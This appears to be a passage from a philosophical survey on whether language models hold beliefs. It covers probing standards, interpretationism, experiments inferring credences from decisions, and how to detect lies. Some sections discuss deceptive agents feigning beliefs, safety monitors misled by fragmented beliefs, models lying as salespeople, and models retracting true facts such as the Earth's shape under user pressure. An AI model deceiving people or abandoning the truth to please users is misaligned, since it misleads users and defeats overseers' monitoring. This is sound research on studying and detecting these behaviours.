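**Uniformity** means that the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where the researchers don't know the answers.

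They admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track truth with a different code for each subject, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. What counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers. If researchers had a theory that predicted the right layer for each sentence, they could still count a representation that moved between layers as uniform.

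Uniformity alone is not enough to identify belief, since a model might mark plural nouns in the same way in every subject area. Researchers also cannot confirm that a probe stays accurate on questions whose answers they don't know, although they could at least test its coherence on those questions.

For an internal representation to count as a belief, the model should use it as one when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an experiment in which a user is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it along the truth direction towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

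The new advice is worse, but it makes sense for someone who no longer believes in umbrellas. If the model had recommended the apple or produced gibberish, the researchers might simply have damaged it. The example is also more demanding than the interventions of Marks and Tegmark, who changed whether a model labelled statements true or false. Here the belief has to affect practical advice, even though the user never asks whether anything is true.

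It is generally hard to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, because a belief's effects depend on the model's goals. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely as the next word and "are" less likely. They can't predict the effect of changing a belief so simply, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but will say different things. A representation that the model uses is not necessarily a belief, since goals and suppositions also affect what a model writes.

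*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the standards to a model's representations of emotions. It finds that the evidence is strongest for use, partial for coherence, and insufficient for uniformity. Accuracy has no counterpart for emotions because an emotion, unlike a belief, has no fact to be right about. Accuracy therefore helps to distinguish belief from other states that guide behaviour, though it can't identify belief by itself.

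### Degrees, and comparison with Harding

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. People are not perfectly coherent, but it is still useful to say they have beliefs. The better a representation meets the standards, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach for coherence. It reports that sets of probabilities from probes are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustment to become so. It also treats the probabilities as estimates of how well a model's representations support a statement, rather than as direct readings of its credences.

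The drawback of this flexibility is that Herrmann and Levinstein give no threshold and no rule for weighing one standard against another. So two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model with high accuracy and poor uniformity has beliefs.

Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Levinstein and Herrmann had adopted the second condition, about use. Herrmann and Levinstein match her information condition with their accuracy condition, and her use condition with their own. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant, because any representation of truth could give a sentence the wrong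 value, and researchers deliberately switch the values when they test for use. Their other two conditions, coherence and uniformity, have no equivalent in Harding's list.

Yetman also requires a representation to carry information and play a causal role in behaviour, but he objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. This is a problem for tests that measure use only by whether performance improves when beliefs become more accurate. The umbrella test is less vulnerable to it if researchers check whether the new advice fits the altered belief, not just whether the advice is worse.

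Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time off their list of requirements. People mostly keep their beliefs from day to day and change them when they learn something. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should replace each old credence P(A) with P(A given E). Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers agree less about such rules than about coherence at a single moment, and that methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time were still immature. It is also unclear what should stay stable. Training changes a model's weights, so its beliefs may reasonably change too, and an ordinary model carries nothing from one conversation to the next. They suggest that some stability within a conversation may be a fair requirement.

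### Representations without settled dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein give this missing element more weight. They assess language models against five kinds of condition that philosophers have placed on representations: carrying information, having causal effects, supporting ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what they represent, and arising from a process of selection. They conclude that models meet all of them to a significant degree. For example, GPT-3 had learned only from text, but after seeing a few numerical codes for shades of red, it could work out codes for shades of blue. This suggests that its internal arrangement of colours resembles the real one.

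But a system can represent a colour or a board without believing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein say that beliefs also require dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. They consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, its internal states may not guide it steadily enough to count as beliefs. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it without changing its beliefs.

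Coding agents have strengthened the case for dispositions. They break a task into steps, write code, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, partly because users set the agents' goals and partly because each session starts without memories of the last. Neither seems a strong reason to deny that the agents have *beliefs*. Employees have beliefs even when others set their goals, and people who can't form new memories still believe it is raining when they see rain through the window. Sensitivity to wording is a better reason for doubt, because it affects what the agent takes to be true during a single task.

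Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether models tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to decide what to write, which is the mechanism Herrmann and Levinstein were looking for. Their confident answer about representation therefore does not settle whether models have beliefs.

### Acceptance and fragments

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that even a state that met the four standards might be acceptance rather than belief. Acceptance means treating something as true for a purpose. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent, build a consistent case on it and act accordingly, without believing it.

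Acceptance can guide behaviour in many subjects, and it has to be fairly coherent to be useful. Accuracy might not distinguish it from belief either, because a model would usually have no reason to accept anything false about the settled facts in test sets. Friedman and Duede say the difference appears when circumstances change. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. They think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

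Their other alternative is that a model's beliefs are fragmented, so different contexts bring out different ones. For example, a driver may take the correct turn every day but give a passenger wrong directions to the same place. A probe that read only the state behind her spoken directions would not detect the belief that guides her driving.

Defenders of the standards can partly answer the fragmentation objection. Herrmann and Levinstein already allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, so fragmentation mainly threatens the idea that one probe could read everything a model believes. This is still a serious problem for a safety monitor, because it might read one fragment correctly while another drives the model's actions. Their uniformity standard covers different subjects, and they would need to extend it to different tasks, such as answering a question and acting on the answer.

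The acceptance objection calls for an additional test, which seems feasible. Researchers could keep the evidence fixed, change the stakes of being wrong, and see whether the probe's reading changes. They could then keep the stakes fixed and add evidence. A belief should respond only to the evidence. Friedman and Duede describe designing suitable data as a research task rather than an impossibility, although they propose studying behaviour first. Like the distinction between information and belief, the distinction between acceptance and belief matters more for accusing a model of lying than for monitoring it, since a state that reliably guides a model's actions is worth monitoring either way.

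Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some evidence that capable models have more than acceptance. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief in each case, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the other answers. Some questions changed the stakes, which affect when a consistent decision-maker should act. For example, if missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, it should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above one in three. If the model has a belief about the patient, changing the stakes should change how confident it needs to be before acting, but its degree of belief should stay the same.

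The most capable models largely fitted this pattern. One number per case predicted their choices well across different stakes, even when Smolin and Wilder described the stakes in a way they had not used to fit their predictions. Less capable models did much worse. The decisions were hypothetical, and Smolin and Wilder inferred belief from answers rather than activations, so their results do not show that any probe measures the internal state behind the choices. Researchers could combine the two approaches by checking whether a probe's reading matches the inferred number, whether it stays the same when only the stakes change, and whether altering what the probe measures shifts the model's choices.

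## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it explains its behaviour well, even if no particular internal state matches the belief. On this view, behavioural evidence like Smolin and Wilder's could be enough to show that a model has beliefs.

### From radical interpretation to language models

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes and what their words mean together, because both affect which sentences the speaker accepts. David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974. He imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a person, and asked how those facts settle what the person believes, wants and means. He answered, roughly, that the right beliefs and desires to attribute are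 those that make the person's behaviour reasonable, given their experience.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the idea to language models. They say that a good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but predicts little, because we can only tell when an apple wants to fall by watching it. "The woman bought coffee because she wanted some" is a better explanation, because it predicts that she will not want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow.

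Suppose a prompt says that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The training data and the weights explain this answer in principle, but in practice nobody could use them to predict it. It is easy to predict if we assume the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Even a made-up detail can fit the pattern, since a model that invents a job for Lu at Harvard will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. But a model that contradicted itself badly enough about Lu would have no beliefs about Lu, and one that did so on every subject would have no beliefs at all.

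Lederman and Mahowald also argue from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, which sounds like Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone. A library could not introduce a new name, because it only passes on meanings that people have given to words. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they admit that a critic could deny that the name refers to anyone. That denial is easy to maintain, because readers can identify Robespierre from the description alone.

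In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define the view more strictly. As Smolin and Wilder quote them, a system has particular beliefs and desires only if we can predict its actions by assuming that it is *rational* and has those beliefs and desires. Incoherent behaviour is a more direct problem for this version. People are often irrational too, so the question is how incoherently a model can behave before we can no longer predict its actions this way.

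### Belief* and quasi-belief

Two philosophers have proposed weaker notions of belief for people who want to avoid arguing about whether a model really believes anything. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is anyone who tends to act and react the way extraverts do, whatever is going on in their brain. Similarly, people who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous tend to say so, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend who does, and feel revolted at the sight of them.

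The last of these tendencies involves conscious experience, and Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any experience could at best be a borderline believer. Because he doesn't expect researchers to agree on whether AI systems are conscious, he defines "belief*", which includes the tendencies to act and infer but leaves out the experience. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and often relies on it when answering other questions.

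Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers does not claim that quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that the language models people interact with are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

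Both terms are useful for prediction. A programmer can predict which libraries a coding agent will use by asking whether it quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux, without first deciding what belief is. Whether a model's behaviour is consistent enough to qualify for either term is an empirical question. Chalmers thinks that current models have a large enough core of consistency. A representationalist could grant that a model has many quasi-beliefs and still deny that it believes anything.

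*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the way people already talk about what chatbots know, believe and want gives some reason to attribute these states to them, provided that the states require nothing as demanding as consciousness. Schwitzgebel would deny that full belief meets this condition, since he thinks that experience is part of it.

### Was behaviour too thin a basis?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein argued that payoff-based tests of belief do not suit language models. Chatbots in 2024 also did little besides produce text.

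Models that act as agents offer more behaviour to observe. An agent that believes a file is in a certain folder will open that folder, and if the file is missing, it will look elsewhere or revise its plan. An observer can compare what the agent reports with what it does next, in situations that nobody designed to test belief. For ordinary beliefs like this, behaviour no longer seems too limited to support attributing them.

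An agent's beliefs are still hard to separate from its goals. An agent that skips a test might believe that its code works, or it might not care whether it does. A deceptive agent could act for a long time as if it believed something false. To identify its actual belief, an interpretationist would have to find situations where keeping up the pretence kept the agent from getting something it wanted. Herrmann and Levinstein's caution still seems right about deception, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

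### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder dealt with the problem of goals by stating the goal in the prompt. They tested nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

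Each case had 16 questions. Three were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 required a decision. Twelve of those 13 came in matched sets of three.

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if the event occurs, loss if not | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 points, 1 point | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 points, 1 point | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 points, 1 point | 9 times |
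| 5% | 19 points, 1 point | 19 times |

The three framings in each row should produce the same choice. If the probability is p and the possible gain is r points, accepting the bet earns rp − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is rp for doing nothing and 1 − p for acting, so acting is better above the same threshold. In the first row, a model with a credence of 0.4 should act in all three framings, and one with a credence of 0.3 should act in none.

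Smolin and Wilder then gave each case one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to represent the model's degree of belief. For each decision question j, they assumed that

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z), with β above zero

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for all cases in an area, so only z can explain why a model acts in one case and not in another. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. The formula also gives the threshold that the model really uses for each question, which is the value of z at which it acts half the time.

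Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number per case barely improved the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate when the fitting had excluded the new cases' framing, subject area or both.

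For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weak models' stated probabilities were less predictive, and their thresholds shifted with the framing. They often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion. This gap largely disappeared in the strongest model.

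Another of their checks, which bears directly on latent knowledge, compares patients for whom a model's inferred belief is the same. If the patients the model chose to screen had the disease more often than the others, its choices must have drawn on information that the inferred belief left out. The choices of highly capable models drew on little such information. The check cannot detect information that a model has but does not use in its choices.

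Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also say that they tested only single decisions, and that models may produce the pattern quite differently from people. A medical risk calculator with a decision rule attached would pass the kidney test perfectly, yet few people would credit it with beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that a simple formula explains everything the calculator does, whereas no simple formula covers patients, Werewolf and social science. If so, much of the case for belief rests on the modest range of these three subjects.

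Models seem to be worse at reporting their reasons than their probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones, but the model named the main factor in the formula only 61% of the time. Some of this mismatch may come from the formula, which is only a reconstruction of how the model chose.

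### Doubts about stated credences

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that such credences plausibly exist, and that the usual ways of measuring them may not work. One method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that a model chooses its words partly at random, so it could have given a different number. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but those counts depend on a setting called temperature. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 75% and "no" 25% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 90% and 10%, even though the model's weights, and presumably its credence, stay the same.

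A third method treats the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" as its credence. But the model might also output "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words helps, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

These are good reasons not to equate a credence with any single output, but weaker reasons to think that the outputs reveal nothing, since noisy measurements can still be informative. Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy measurement of z, and their results suggest that stated probabilities are informative in capable models. They also used a sampling temperature of 1, the setting that Keeling and Street consider least arbitrary. But Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour,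 and successful prediction does not show that z corresponds to such a state.

Other researchers have tested whether stated credences are consistent with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that answers from different conversations often break basic rules of probability, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models also failed to update accurately on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that larger and more capable models update more closely to the way the theorem requires, at least among models that have had only the initial training on text.

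Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a patient having a disease, and an 80% probability to a positive test if the patient has it and 20% if not. After a positive test, its credence should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A credence of 50% would be inconsistent with its other probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that some ways of presenting evidence to a model led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led it to use a rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task, which they take to mean that the model's probabilities were wrong to begin with, so in the example 50% could be closer to the truth than 31%.

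This is evidence against models having precise and coherent credences, but weaker evidence against their having beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can sincerely act on beliefs that do not form a consistent set of probabilities. For an interpretationist, a gap between what a model says it believes and what it does would be more serious. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, argue that this gap exists, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that it was small in the most capable models they tested.

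### Models that give way under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of five obviously false claims, including that the Earth is flat, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In each conversation, the user tried 20 tactics in turn, such as appealing to friendship or arguing that a model cannot really know anything. None of the tactics included evidence for the false claim.

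Every model retracted facts at some point. Some of the newer ones kept affirming a fact after appeals to friendship but retracted it after philosophical arguments, first agreeing that their confidence only reflected their training. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts were not core beliefs for the models under the conditions they tested.

The standard for giving way was low, since suspending judgment counted and a single instance in five runs was enough. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations, and they acknowledge that a model might have been playing along without saying so. In one of their examples, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and then described a sun circling overhead like a lamp on a ceiling, which sounds more like storytelling than a change of mind. A better test would be to ask the model next to plan a flight or work out a time difference.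 If it still relied on a round Earth, the best explanation of its overall behaviour would be that it had never stopped believing the Earth was round.

### Whose belief is it?

If models are coherent within a conversation but not between conversations, it matters what the believer is. It could be the model (one set of weights), an instance (the model together with the text in one context window), or a persona (a character the model adopts). Smolin and Wilder cite Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where Is the Mind?* (2026) among the works that distinguish these candidates. Contradictions between two conversations count against the model having a belief, but not against each instance having one, since two instances can disagree just as two people can. In his Simons Foundation talk, Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation rather than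 with the abstract model.

Smolin and Wilder tested the first two candidates on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per area, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning. The researchers made five copies of the conversation after each passage and asked each copy for a probability. About half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. This figure does not measure how far apart the answers were.

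In a further test, the copies answered all 16 questions. Predicting one answer from another usually worked better when both followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. But it typically had some success even across passages, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute beliefs about settled facts, such as the capital of France, to the model, and judgments that depend on a particular line of reasoning to the instance.

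Smolin and Wilder did not vary the persona, but their method could be extended to do so. Researchers could check whether a persona's answers in one conversation predict its answers in another, and whether they do so better than a different persona's answers. If they did, that would be a behavioural reason to treat the persona as a believer.

### What MASK counts as a lie

Richard Ren and colleagues published the MASK benchmark in 2025 to measure honesty separately from accuracy. According to Smolin and Wilder, this approach assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and identify lies by comparing its statements with them. A model that repeats a misconception it believes would therefore count as inaccurate but honest.

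Suppose a model calls a drug dangerous in a neutral conversation but safe when prompted to act as a salesperson. To call the second statement a lie, researchers have to assume that the neutral answer revealed a belief and that the belief persisted in the sales conversation. Smolin and Wilder's results support the first assumption for capable models. The second assumption is fairly secure if the belief belongs to the model. If it belongs to the instance, the sales conversation might have produced a different belief, either through pressure or because the model happened to reason differently. If it belongs to the persona, the salesperson might be sincere, which is the same difficulty that role-play raises for probes.

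Researchers could instead elicit the belief in the sales conversation, but the pressure that produced the false statement might distort that answer too. They could reduce this risk by copying the conversation right after the model says the drug is safe, as in the branching test. Each copy would get a different task in which the danger matters and lying brings no advantage, such as deciding which medicines to keep away from children. If the copies consistently treat the drug as dangerous, an interpretationist has good reason to call the statement a lie. If they treat it as safe, the instance may have come to believe its own sales pitch, or it may still be pretending.
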